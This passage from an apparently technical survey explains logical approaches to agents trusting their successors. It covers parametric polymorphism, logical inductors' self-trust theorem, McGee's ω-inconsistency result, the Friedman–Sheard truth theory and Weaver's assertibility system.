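Another objection is that the paradox requires an endless chain of successors. If the first agent imposes a well-founded order by giving each successor a smaller ordinal than its parent, the chain must end, and the last agent presses the button. This gives the agents' induction the base case it lacked. For example, Fallenstein and Soares start the uniform reflection hierarchy from ZFC. If the first agent uses T₇, the agents can put off pressing the button at most seven times before one of them has only ZFC and presses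 it.

This is a complete answer for the button, but not for goals that require endless work. If the lighthouse keepers used the same theories, the eighth would have only ZFC and could not use the argument to approve a replacement. A larger ordinal would only postpone this, which is not enough because the lighthouse has to keep flashing forever.

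## Weaker guarantees a successor can inherit: finite horizons and probabilities

The lighthouse keepers run out of replacements because each keeper's theory has one fewer round of reflection than the previous keeper's. Benja Fallenstein found a way for every agent in an endless line to use the same theory. In exchange, each agent proves only that its plan works for κ steps, where κ is an unspecified number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this method parametric polymorphism, a programming term for code that works with any type of data.

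### One theory with an unspecified number

We add a constant κ to the language of PA. The theory Tκ consists of PA, with induction for formulas that mention κ, and one further axiom for each formula φ(x, κ):

κ > 0 → for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

The diagonal lemma allows these axioms to refer to Tκ itself. In "Tκ proves φ(x, κ)", κ is only a symbol in the formula, so whether a proof exists does not depend on the value of κ. If an agent learns that such a proof exists and κ is not 0, it may conclude φ(x, κ − 1).

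The axiom must lower κ. Suppose it ended with φ(x, κ) instead. Then Tκ would prove "if κ = 0 is provable, then κ = 0", by the axiom if κ > 0 and trivially if κ = 0. By Löb's theorem, Tκ would prove κ = 0, so the axiom would never apply.

With κ lowered, every theorem of Tκ is true of the ordinary numbers, whatever number κ stands for. We prove this by induction.

1. Let κ be 0. Each new axiom begins "if 0 > 0", so it is trivially true. All the axioms are therefore true, and so are all the theorems.
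2. Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. Each new axiom states that if Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, n) holds. This is correct by our supposition, so all the axioms and theorems are true when κ is n + 1.

Gödel's second theorem still applies. When φ is ⊥, the new axiom gives κ > 0 → Con(Tκ), but Tκ does not prove κ > 0, because all its axioms hold when κ is 0. Tκ also proves no new sentences of ordinary arithmetic. If a sentence does not mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout its proof gives a proof in PA.

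### A parent and child that are safe for κ steps

Suppose a line of controllers operates the gates of a reservoir. Write Safe(s, k) for "the reservoir does not overflow in the k steps starting with step s". The controller in charge at step s takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action leads to Safe(s, κ). If it finds no such proof, it closes the inlet permanently, which Tκ proves will prevent any overflow.

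At step s, a parent considers handing over to a child that follows the same rule from step s + 1. The parent can verify that the reservoir won't overflow during the handover. It reasons in Tκ as follows.

1. If κ = 0, then Safe(s, κ) is trivially true, because it covers no steps.
2. Suppose κ > 0. If the child takes an action b, then Tκ proves "if the child takes b, then Safe(s + 1, κ)".
3. By the new axiom, if the child takes b, then Safe(s + 1, κ − 1).
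4. If the child closes the inlet instead, Safe(s + 1, κ − 1) also holds.
5. Step s is safe too, so in either case Safe(s, κ).

The parent has proved what its criterion requires, without predicting b. The child and every later controller can use the same argument, in the same theory, for their own successors.

We can conclude more than the controllers can. We know that Tκ is sound for every value of κ, so the parent's theorem holds for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and the reservoir never overflows. The parent has proved only the version with κ. It could also prove "no overflow for 1,000 steps", or for any other particular number, by simulating the reservoir and the later controllers. But the argument above does not give it a proof of "for every n, no overflow for n steps".

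In ordinary logic, if we prove something about a constant c and no axiom mentions c, we can conclude that it holds for everything. The axioms of Tκ do mention κ, so this rule does not apply. Adding it would be a mistake, because Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Con(Tκ)". With the rule, it would also prove "for every n, if n > 0, then Con(Tκ)", and therefore its own consistency.

Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories has the opposite tradeoff. Each agent proves that the disaster never happens, but its successor has a weaker theory.

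### Goals that do not fit, and ordinals in place of numbers

The method works for the reservoir because one safe step today and a guarantee of κ − 1 safe steps starting tomorrow add up to κ safe steps. Other goals don't combine this way. Suppose a courier's successor proves that a letter will arrive, a sentence that doesn't mention κ. The courier can conclude only that the letter will arrive if κ > 0, which is weaker than what its successor proved. Weakening everyone's criterion to "if κ > 0, the letter will arrive" doesn't help, because the successor would then prove this, and the courier could conclude only that the letter will arrive if κ > 1.

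We could instead require the letter to arrive within κ steps, but then the courier must also handle the case κ = 0, in which it cannot rely on its successor's proofs. This rules out procrastination, since no agent can prove the case κ = 0 by leaving the work to its successor. It also rules out reasonable delays. A courier that needs three steps could aim for κ + 3, but it would have to prove without the axiom that the letter can arrive in three steps.

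Comparing plans raises a similar difficulty. If a plan has to do at least as well as the default over the next κ steps, it also has to do so over one step, two steps and so on. The criterion therefore rejects any plan that does worse than the default at first, even if it does better later. The discounted comparison S(a, m) + R(m) ≥ S(d, k) avoids this, because R(m) leaves room for later gains. An agent can aim to prove it for all m and k up to κ.

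In a transfinite variant, κ stands for an ordinal in some natural notation. The axiom now allows an agent to lower κ to any smaller ordinal:

For every β < κ and every x, if Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, β).

The soundness proof is the same, with transfinite induction in place of ordinary induction.

This variant can handle the courier's letter without a fixed deadline. Each courier carries an ordinal counter c and may pass the letter only to a courier with a lower counter. A courier takes an action only if Tκ, assuming the courier takes that action, proves "if c ≤ κ, the letter will arrive". If it finds no proof, it delivers the letter itself. A courier with counter c that passes the letter to one with counter d can reason as follows.

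1. Suppose c ≤ κ. Since d < c, also d < κ.
2. If the second courier takes an action b, Tκ proves "if it takes b and d ≤ κ, the letter will arrive".
3. By the axiom, with d for β, the same holds with κ replaced by d. The condition becomes d ≤ d, which is true, so the letter will arrive.

The counters work like the levels of the reflection hierarchy. A first courier with counter ω must choose a finite counter for the second, while one with ω + 1 can give the second ω and let it choose a finite counter for the third. Here all the couriers use the same theory, but their counters must still decrease, so the line of couriers is finite.

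### An implementation in a proof assistant

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of this idea in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which allows quantification over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Their paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, starts with the principle "if φ is provable, then φ".

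HOL cannot prove this principle for itself, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a large cardinal exists, an infinite size so great that the sets smaller than it provide a model of HOL. They built this model inside HOL. Since HOL's rules are sound, every provable sentence is true in the model. They must then show that a given φ means the same inside the model as outside it. HOL cannot define truth for all its own sentences, so their software proves this separately for each φ.

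One large cardinal justifies one use of the principle. For systems that replace themselves, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals and replaced the variable number κ with a variable model, a technique they called "model polymorphism". The hierarchy is a far stronger assumption than any in the arithmetical version, because a practical proof assistant needs a much richer language than PA.

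### Agents with degrees of belief

An agent with degrees of belief can act without a proof by assigning probabilities to sentences and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. However, he did not show that agents that reason this way could approve their successors.

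To discuss self-trust, we need a probability assignment that can refer to itself. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász constructed one in 2013, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Let Pr be an assignment of probabilities to sentences that obeys the usual laws. In particular, logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and Pr(φ) and Pr(¬φ) add up to 1. The language has a symbol P for the assignment itself, so a sentence can state, for example, that P(φ) is greater than one half. Their reflection principle covers every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

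*If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

An agent with such beliefs knows its own probabilities to any finite precision. Christiano and colleagues proved that for every consistent theory with enough arithmetic, some probability assignment satisfies the reflection principle and gives every axiom probability 1.

The principle uses open intervals, which exclude their endpoints, because exact self-knowledge is contradictory. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

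1. Suppose Pr(G) < 1. By the reflection principle, Pr gives probability 1 to "P(G) < 1". This sentence is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) = 1, contrary to the supposition.
2. Therefore Pr(G) = 1. The agent is certain of G, and so it is certain that P(G) < 1, which is false.
3. If the agent also knew the exact value, it would be certain that P(G) = 1, and its beliefs would be contradictory.

Open intervals also make the existence proof possible. It uses a fixed-point theorem, which requires that small changes in Pr do not invalidate the statements to which Pr must assign probability 1. If Pr(φ) lies strictly between a and b, it still does after a small enough change, but any change to Pr(φ) makes a statement of its exact value false.

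Open intervals remove the contradiction, but the beliefs that the agent holds with certainty are still ω-inconsistent, like the theorems of Herreshoff's theories. Since Pr(G) = 1, the reflection principle makes the agent certain, for each positive integer n, that P(G) > 1 − 1/n. The agent is also certain that P(G) < 1, which means that P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n for some n. This argument uses only the reflection principle and the laws of probability, so it applies to every assignment that satisfies the principle.

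The agent also cannot be certain that it satisfies the principle. Suppose it were certain of one instance, that if P(G) < 1, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(G) < 1". If it is also certain that P gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities, it can replace the quoted sentence with G. It is then certain that P(G) < 1 implies P(G) = 1, and therefore that P(G) is not less than 1. But it is already certain that P(G) < 1.

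### Logical inductors

Christiano and colleagues' assignment exists, but no program can compute it. In the 2016 paper *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor designed a computable alternative. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to finitely many sentences on day 1, day 2 and so on, while a separate program gradually lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. On any given day, the inductor's probabilities do not reflect all the consequences of the theory, and its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary.

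A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that if your beliefs violate them, a bookmaker can offer you bets that you will accept and are sure to lose money on. Demski and colleagues point out that this bookmaker knows every logical consequence of your beliefs. Someone who knows more than you do can naturally win your money. In logical induction, therefore, the opponents have limited computing time.

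The probabilities serve as market prices. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true. The defining condition, as stated in *Math for AI safety* (2026), is that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit by trading these shares. To calculate a trader's profit on a given day, we consider every assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far do not rule out.

Many good properties follow from this one condition. Suppose, for example, that a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … whose shortest proofs may be extremely long. If the inductor kept pricing φₙ well below 1 on day n, a trader could buy each theorem and make an unlimited profit as the proofs appeared. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach 1, even if nobody finds a proof until much later.

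### The self-trust theorem

On day n, the inductor may have to consider the opinion it will hold on some later day f(n), such as day 2ⁿ. It cannot work out that opinion in advance, just as a parent cannot predict its successor's choices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the inductor still trusts its later opinion in the following sense.

Suppose a fast program lists sentences φₙ, and let pₙ be a probability threshold for each day, computed from the prices up to then. Let Jₙ be 1 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is clearly above pₙ and 0 if it is not above pₙ, with a continuous transition in between. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n, and let [φₙ] be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

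Eₙ([φₙ] · Jₙ) ≥ pₙ · Eₙ(Jₙ) − εₙ, where the error εₙ tends to 0.

For example, suppose the inductor assigns probability 0.5 to its later probability for φₙ being clearly above 0.9. Ignoring the narrow transition zone, it must then assign at least about 0.45 to "my later probability is above 0.9, and φₙ is true". So its current probability for φₙ, conditional on its later probability being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9.

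If the inductor repeatedly violated the inequality by a fixed amount, a trader could buy a contract on day n that pays [φₙ] · Jₙ. By day f(n), the value of Jₙ is known. If Jₙ is positive, φₙ costs more than pₙ, so the trader can sell the contract at a profit.

The continuous transition has the same purpose as the open intervals in the reflection principle. With a sharp threshold, we could let φₙ state that its own price on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and a price just above the threshold would make φₙ false.

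Löb's theorem does not prevent this form of self-trust, because the inductor only adjusts a probability and never concludes φₙ from the existence of a later opinion. The guarantee also allows for error, but it gives no bound on εₙ for a particular day. A parent that must decide on day 100 whether to build a successor knows that its trust in its later opinions will become reliable in the limit, but not how large the error is on day 100.

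### Near certainty about each case but not about all of them

Let A(n) again be "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in PA". PA proves each A(n) by calculation, so the probability that a logical inductor for PA assigns to each one approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for any computable function h, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no contradiction of length up to h(n) also approaches 1, even if h grows so fast that the inductor could never search all the proofs up to that length.

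The probability of the general claim Con(PA) also approaches a limit, but one strictly between 0 and 1. The limit is below 1 because the price of ¬Con(PA) cannot approach 0. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend at most one dollar in total but own more and more shares. PA never refutes ¬Con(PA), so the accounting rule must always include the case in which every share pays a dollar. In that case the trader's profit would grow without bound, which the defining condition rules out.

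These limiting probabilities violate a condition that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 for probabilities over statements about numbers:

*The probability of "for every n, φ(n)" is the limit, as k increases, of the probability of "φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(k)".*

Every finite conjunction of instances of A(n) has a limiting probability of 1, but the general claim does not. In the preface paradox, an author believes every sentence of a book but doubts that all of them are true, because small doubts about individual sentences add up. The doubt about the general claim has a different source, since no doubt remains about any finite number of cases.

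No computable process can improve the inductor so that it satisfies Gaifman's condition, even in the limit. Suppose an assignment satisfies the condition and gives PA's axioms probability 1. Then it gives probability 1 to every true sentence that a calculation can verify. If "for every n, φ(n)" is true and each φ(n) has probability 1, then so do the finite conjunctions and, by Gaifman's condition, the general claim. If "for some n, φ(n)" is true, it follows from a true instance, so it has probability 1 if that instance does. Repeating these steps for more complicated sentences shows that every true arithmetical sentence has probability 1. If a program's probabilities converged to this assignment, a formula of arithmetic could define arithmetical truth as "the limit is 1", which Tarski's theorem rules out.

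Satisfying only part of the condition has its own drawback. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that a computable process gives some true Π2 sentences arbitrarily low limiting probabilities if it becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence in the limit and its limiting probabilities obey the usual laws of probability. For any small ε > 0, let R be a sentence equivalent to "on infinitely many days, the process gives R a probability below ε".

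1. Suppose R is false. Then from some day N on, the process always gives R a probability of at least ε.
2. "From day N on, the process gives R at least ε" is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability approaches 1.
3. This sentence implies ¬R, so the probability of R approaches 0, which contradicts step 1.
4. Therefore R is true, and its probability is below ε on infinitely many days. Its limit is at most ε.

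PA can always derive the instances of a general claim, but a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences on any given day. It may give "for every x, φ(x)" a high probability while some instance φ(c) is too long for it to have considered. Demski and colleagues report that Martín Soto proposed an extra requirement, universal instantiation, under which belief in a general claim carries over to such long instances to the same degree.

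### When an agent prefers not to modify itself

For agents that maximise expected utility, Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preference instead of proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They apply this definition to a single agent at different moments, using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

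In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. Trust is easy to prove in this version if the environment rewards only outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification behaves outwardly like some policy without it, so self-modification offers no advantage. But the result does not satisfy the Vingean principle, because the agent has already chosen all its future actions and has nobody to trust.

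Their main theorem concerns the other version, in which the agent chooses each action separately and does not know what it will choose later. A modification may force a single later action, and the proof compares forcing that action with leaving the choice open.

1. Forcing the action is worth the same as acting identically now and later choosing that action anyway.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best possible pair of choices, one now and one later.
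3. Leaving the later choice to the agent's usual procedure is worth at least as much as the best pair.
4. So the agent never strictly prefers to force the action.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose the agent estimates tomorrow's options at 5 for turning left and 6 for turning right, and knows it will take whichever it then rates higher. Step 3 requires it to expect at least 6 from leaving the choice open. If it feared a miscalculation and expected only 5.5, it would rather force itself to turn right. Demski and colleagues admit that this requirement is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also need the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which brings back the difficulties with self-reference.

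*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption behind step 3. If the agent's expectation from leaving the choice open falls short by at most ε, its preference for self-modification is also at most ε, because the other steps do not enlarge the error. The paper then considers an agent that makes the choice repeatedly and learns from its rewards. Under further assumptions about how the choices interact, the agent's average preference for self-modification over the first n rounds tends to 0 as n grows.

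An average that tends to 0 is a weak guarantee when changes are permanent. The agent could strongly prefer to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By round n, it has done so only about √n times, so the average still tends to 0, but one harmful modification might end the line of trustworthy successors. Demski and colleagues note a related limit on learning. If a modification changes infinitely many later choices, the agent never observes all its consequences within a finite time.

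They also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do and that it always works. Demski removed this assumption in another 2025 paper, *Communication & Trust*, which treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. In *understanding trust project update* (January 2026), Demski calls the change an incremental improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites this line of work when discussing systems based on language models. If a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, guarantees for the old mechanism need to be checked again. It is an open question how well they hold over long sequences of updates.

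### Trust between two different reasoners

A logical inductor's self-trust applies to its own later probabilities. A successor built by someone else, or to a different design, may reason differently, so the parent needs a standard for trusting probabilities from another source.

The strictest common standard is what philosophers call reflection, under which you adopt an expert's probabilities as soon as you learn them. This requires an expert who is certain of their own probabilities. Suppose you learn that the expert's probabilities are Q. You are now certain of this, so if you adopt Q, Q must also give probability 1 to "the expert's probabilities are Q". Neither Christiano and colleagues' probability assignment nor a logical inductor gives probability 1 to an exact description of its own probabilities.

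Total trust is less demanding. *Local Trust* explains that if you learn the expert's estimate of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, is at least t, your estimate should also be at least t. Total trust allows the expert to be unsure of their own opinions. The self-trust theorem has the same form, with the inductor's later self as the expert, except that it allows an error that vanishes over time.

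Total trust matters for delegation because of a result in *Deference Done Better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst and colleagues. Under standard conditions, you totally trust an expert exactly when, for every decision, you would rather let the expert's probabilities guide your choice than use your own. This assumes that the expert will use those probabilities to pursue your goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that the equivalence no longer holds if the expert's values differ from yours. You then have to weigh the expert's better knowledge against the difference in values, so it may be a mistake to delegate to an expert even if you totally trust their beliefs.

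Demski now works on total trust between two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, the research training programme where Demski is a mentor. Demski asks when the first should trust the second.

In *what comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski describes a project with Anson Berns that extends the results of *Deference Done Better* to this setting. They use the resulting abstract criterion for trustworthiness to test specific proposals. Berns has focused on negative results and Demski on positive ones. They developed the proofs with AI models and checked them in the proof assistant Lean. Several times, they found large gaps between a theorem as described in words and the statement Lean had verified. Demski was still working through the results and rewriting them by hand.

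Demski lists several ways the model is too simple. It leaves out updateless reasoning and self-fulfilling predictions. It also covers only which behaviour to reward in training, not whether the trained system will adopt the intended goal.

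## Truth, assertibility and knowledge predicates that apply to the agent itself

A logical inductor's language can describe the inductor's own probabilities. We can also give an agent a word for "true", and then it can express trust in a whole theory S as one sentence instead of one axiom for each formula:

*For every sentence x, if S proves x, then x is true.*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) calls this the Global Reflection Principle. No arithmetical formula defines truth, so "φ is true" has to be expressed with a new predicate, True(φ), which needs its own axioms. Tarski's clauses give the natural axioms for arithmetical sentences. An equation is true if both sides have the same value, ¬φ is true if φ is not, a conjunction is true if both parts are, and "for every n, φ(n)" is true if every φ(n) is.

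If we add these axioms to PA and allow induction for formulas that contain True, the resulting theory proves that everything PA proves is true, by induction on the length of PA proofs. If we leave out this extra induction and instead add the Global Reflection Principle for PA, which is a single sentence, we get exactly the arithmetical theorems of the infinitely many finite levels of the uniform reflection hierarchy over PA.

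However, an agent that uses these axioms reasons in a theory larger than PA. Some of that theory's theorems contain the word "true", and Tarski's axioms do not cover those sentences. To trust all of its own reasoning, the agent needs a predicate that applies to sentences containing that same predicate.

### McGee's theorem

Such a predicate cannot satisfy True(φ) ↔ φ for every φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a liar sentence λ, equivalent to "λ is not true", and the equivalence for λ is a contradiction. In 1985 Vann McGee showed that much weaker conditions also cause trouble. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, states them for any theory S that contains a little arithmetic:

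- Introduction: if S proves φ, then S proves True(φ).
- Consistency: S proves that if ¬φ is true, then φ is not true.
- Implication: S proves that if φ → ψ and φ are true, so is ψ.
- Generalisation: S proves that if φ(n) is true for every n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is true.

By McGee's theorem, every such theory is ω-inconsistent. The conditions do not include "if φ is true, then φ", so the theorem applies even to agents that do not accept that principle. Generalisation is the step from all the instances to the general claim. This step fails for provability in PA, as Goodstein sequences show, but it looks obvious for truth.

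Let φ[0] be φ, let φ[1] be "φ is true", let φ[2] be "'φ is true' is true", and so on. Call φ ω-true if φ[n] is true for every n. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ equivalent to "γ is not ω-true". We reason in S.

1. Suppose γ is ω-true. Then γ[0] is true, and γ[0] is γ.
2. By Introduction and Implication, S can replace γ with its equivalent inside True. So "γ is not ω-true" is true.
3. By the supposition, γ[n + 1] is also true for every n. But γ[n + 1] is the sentence "γ[n] is true". By Generalisation, "for every n, γ[n] is true" is true. In other words, "γ is ω-true" is true.
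4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict Consistency. So γ is not ω-true.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to γ, so S proves γ.
6. By Introduction, S proves that γ[0] is true, that γ[1] is true, that γ[2] is true, and so on.

By line 4, S also proves that for some n, γ[n] is not true, so it is ω-inconsistent.

Stern derives McGee's theorem from Löb's. If S may use the ω-rule, then "ω-true" satisfies D1, D2 and D3, the three conditions used to prove Löb's theorem. Consistency lets S prove that 0 = 1 is not ω-true, and therefore that if 0 = 1 is ω-true, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem for "ω-true", S with the ω-rule proves 0 = 1. McGee's theorem is therefore a relative of Gödel's second theorem.

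The argument does not depend on what the predicate means. Fjellstad identifies McGee's conditions with those of a standard logic of obligation, with quantifiers added. They are also natural conditions for an ideal believer, one that believes everything it proves, never believes both a sentence and its negation, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and believes a general claim if it believes every instance. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) applies McGee's argument to probability. A system of axioms for an agent's probabilities about its own probabilities is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which the paper describes as "almost as bad as full inconsistency".

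### The Friedman–Sheard theory

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard proposed a theory in 1987 that satisfies all of McGee's conditions. Hayashi and Leigh (2025), in *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability*, give a compact definition. The theory, FS, consists of PA, Tarski's axioms extended to sentences that contain True, and two rules:

- If FS proves φ, it proves True(φ).
- If FS proves True(φ), it proves φ.

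The second rule cannot become an axiom scheme. If FS had True(φ) → φ for every φ, it would also have True(¬φ) → ¬φ, and therefore φ → ¬True(¬φ). By the axiom for negation, this gives φ → True(φ). FS would then prove True(φ) ↔ φ for every φ, which leads to the contradiction from λ.

FS is ω-inconsistent by McGee's theorem, yet all its arithmetical theorems are true. To see why, we can interpret True over the ordinary natural numbers in stages. At stage 0, any set of sentences may count as true. At each later stage, the sentences that count as true are exactly those that held at the stage before. Tarski's axioms hold from stage 1 on, and each use of the first rule delays a theorem by at most one stage, so every theorem of FS holds at all sufficiently late stages. An arithmetical sentence has the same truth value at every stage, so if FS proves it, it is true.

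For each n, the statement "γ[n] is true" also holds from some stage on, but at every late stage it fails for some larger n. *Development Processes* (2025) defends FS on this basis. It treats truth as a predicate that applies to different sentences at different stages of a process, while the numbers remain the ordinary ones throughout.

Unlike the agents in Herreshoff's sequence, an agent that reasons in FS would therefore not wait for a bell that never rings. Its errors concern only truth, but they include one about its own reasoning.

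1. FS proves γ, and it can verify that it does.
2. By the first rule, if FS proves γ[n], it proves γ[n + 1]. FS can use this fact in an induction, so it proves "for every n, FS proves γ[n]".
3. FS also proves that for some n, γ[n] is not true.
4. So FS proves that one of its own theorems is not true.

The agent can call any theorem true once it has proved it, but it can also refute the general statement of its self-trust, "everything I prove is true".

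FS can still prove that parts of itself are sound. For each fixed k, it proves the truth of all theorems whose proofs use the first rule at most k times and never use the second. This fits Volker Halbach's result that FS is exactly as strong as a hierarchy with one truth predicate for arithmetic, another for sentences that contain the first, and so on through all the finite levels.

### Yablo's paradox and descending hierarchies

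Unlike McGee's γ, which refers to itself, a paradox that Stephen Yablo published in 1985 seems to need no self-reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* presents it as an infinite list of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃, …, in which each Sₙ is "for every m > n, Sₘ is not true".

1. Suppose some Sₙ is true. Then no later sentence is true, and in particular Sₙ₊₁ is not.
2. But no sentence after Sₙ₊₁ is true either, and Sₙ₊₁ states exactly this. So Sₙ₊₁ is true, which contradicts line 1.
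3. Therefore no Sₙ is true. But then no sentence after S₁ is true, so S₁ is true, which is a contradiction.

Ketland (2005), in *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency*, points out that this argument uses a uniform principle, "for every n, Sₙ is true if and only if no later sentence is". The separate equivalences for S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on do not lead to a contradiction on their own. To see this, take a nonstandard model where True applies only to S_c, for some nonstandard number c. Every Sₙ with an ordinary n is false there, because S_c comes later and True applies to it. True does not apply to any of these Sₙ, so each equivalence holds. The theory of the agents who leave the button unpressed also has only nonstandard models.

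Albert Visser found a similar result for descending hierarchies of truth predicates. In Tarski's hierarchy, each predicate applies to sentences that contain only earlier predicates. In an endless descending hierarchy, each applies to sentences that contain only later ones, so True₀ applies to sentences containing True₁, True₂ and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the equivalences Trueₙ(φ) ↔ φ. We can satisfy any finite number of them by defining the predicates one at a time, starting with the highest index, so the theory is consistent. But no interpretation over the ordinary natural numbers satisfies all the equivalences together. The same failure occurs in an endless line of agents in which each proves the full soundness scheme for the next. Halbach (2002), in *Yablo's Paradox*, groups the results of McGee, Yablo and Visser in a family whose members usually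 lead to ω-inconsistency or the lack of a standard model instead of an outright contradiction.

### Weaver's assertibility system

Weaver, who proved that no consistent theory generalises from its own provability in the way Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a warrant, meaning a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, a warrant is a proof in the ordinary sense of a convincing argument, which need not belong to any fixed formal system. Write W(φ) for "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms are:

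1. W(A or B) if and only if W(A) or W(B).
2. W(A and B) if and only if W(A) and W(B).
3. If W(A(n)) for some n, then W(for some n, A(n)).
4. W(for every n, A(n)) if and only if W(A(n)) for every n.
5. If W(A → B), then W(A) → W(B).
6. Capture: A → W(A).

Weaver justifies capture by stipulating that any proof must be recognisable as a proof, so that a proof of A also yields a proof that A is provable. He leaves out the converse, W(A) → A, which he calls release. Accepting release means accepting that all proofs are valid, including those that use release, and this circularity makes it suspect.

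The logic is intuitionistic, so "A or not A" is not a general law. It holds for ordinary arithmetical sentences, but not for all sentences about assertibility. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If we assume L, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So we can conclude ¬L, and by capture also W(¬L). The argument stops there. If we added release, W(L) would imply L, which contradicts ¬L. So L would not be assertible, which is equivalent to L, and we would have a contradiction. If we instead added "L is assertible or it is not", we could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. If L is assertible, then both L and ¬L are, and therefore 0 = 1 is too. If L is not assertible, then L follows, which contradicts ¬L, and from a contradiction anything follows.

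Let S be PA or an extension of PA in the language of arithmetic whose axioms can be recognised mechanically. Weaver's system S⁺ contains the axioms of S, the axioms of logic and induction for the larger language, and the six axioms for W. Its final axiom, the jump axiom, is "all the axioms listed so far are assertible". Its only rule of inference is modus ponens, in a form that allows "for every n" in front of each line.

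S⁺ proves that everything it proves is assertible. We reason in S⁺.

1. By the jump axiom, all the other axioms are assertible.
2. The jump axiom is an axiom, so by capture it is assertible too.
3. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B, by axiom 5. (Axiom 4 handles the quantifiers in front.)
4. By induction on the length of proofs, every line of every proof in S⁺ is assertible.

S⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S⁺". S⁺ proves that it proves A(n) for every n, by the two-case argument that also refutes reflective coherence. By the result just proved, every A(n) is assertible. Axiom 4 then gives W(for every n, A(n)), which is W(Con(S⁺)).

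This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because without release S⁺ cannot infer Con(S⁺) from W(Con(S⁺)). The theorem also prevents S⁺ from proving that 0 = 1 is unassertible. Since everything provable is assertible, S⁺ would then prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, which is Con(S⁺). Weaver's axioms therefore satisfy only three of McGee's four conditions for W: Introduction, Implication and Generalisation. They do not satisfy Consistency, which would make 0 = 1 unassertible.

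Weaver's main safety result is that if S is sound and A is a false arithmetical sentence, S⁺ does not prove A, W(A), W(W(A)), or any sentence formed by applying W to A more times. The proof builds, in stages, a set of sentences that we can determine to be false. At stage 0, the set includes all false arithmetical sentences. Each later stage adds W(B) for every sentence B that was in the set at the stage before. No axiom of S⁺ enters the set, and modus ponens never leads from sentences outside the set to one inside it.

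### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver proposes a rule for agents that reason in S⁺, under which W(A) licenses any action that A licenses. In Muehlhauser's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver describes someone who wants to build a spaceship but must first establish that it won't explode. If a reliable program reports that a proof of this exists, the builder can infer that "the ship won't explode" is assertible and go ahead without reading the proof.

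The rule also covers cases that a simpler permission to act on provability does not. Suppose the builder can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. In 2014 nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so the builder had only "A, or A is provable". By capture, A gives W(A), and so does the provability of A, so W(A) follows either way. Likewise, if the agent has proved that it can prove A(n) for every n, it can infer that every A(n) is assertible and, by axiom 4, that "for every n, A(n)" is too. It still cannot prove the general claim, but it may act as if it had proved it.

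Letting the agent delete provability predicates from what it proves is unsafe, although it would be simpler. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the predicates turns this into "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent. Weaver's rule does not permit this step, because provability implies assertibility but not vice versa, and because the axioms do not allow us to move an implication between assertibility claims inside W.

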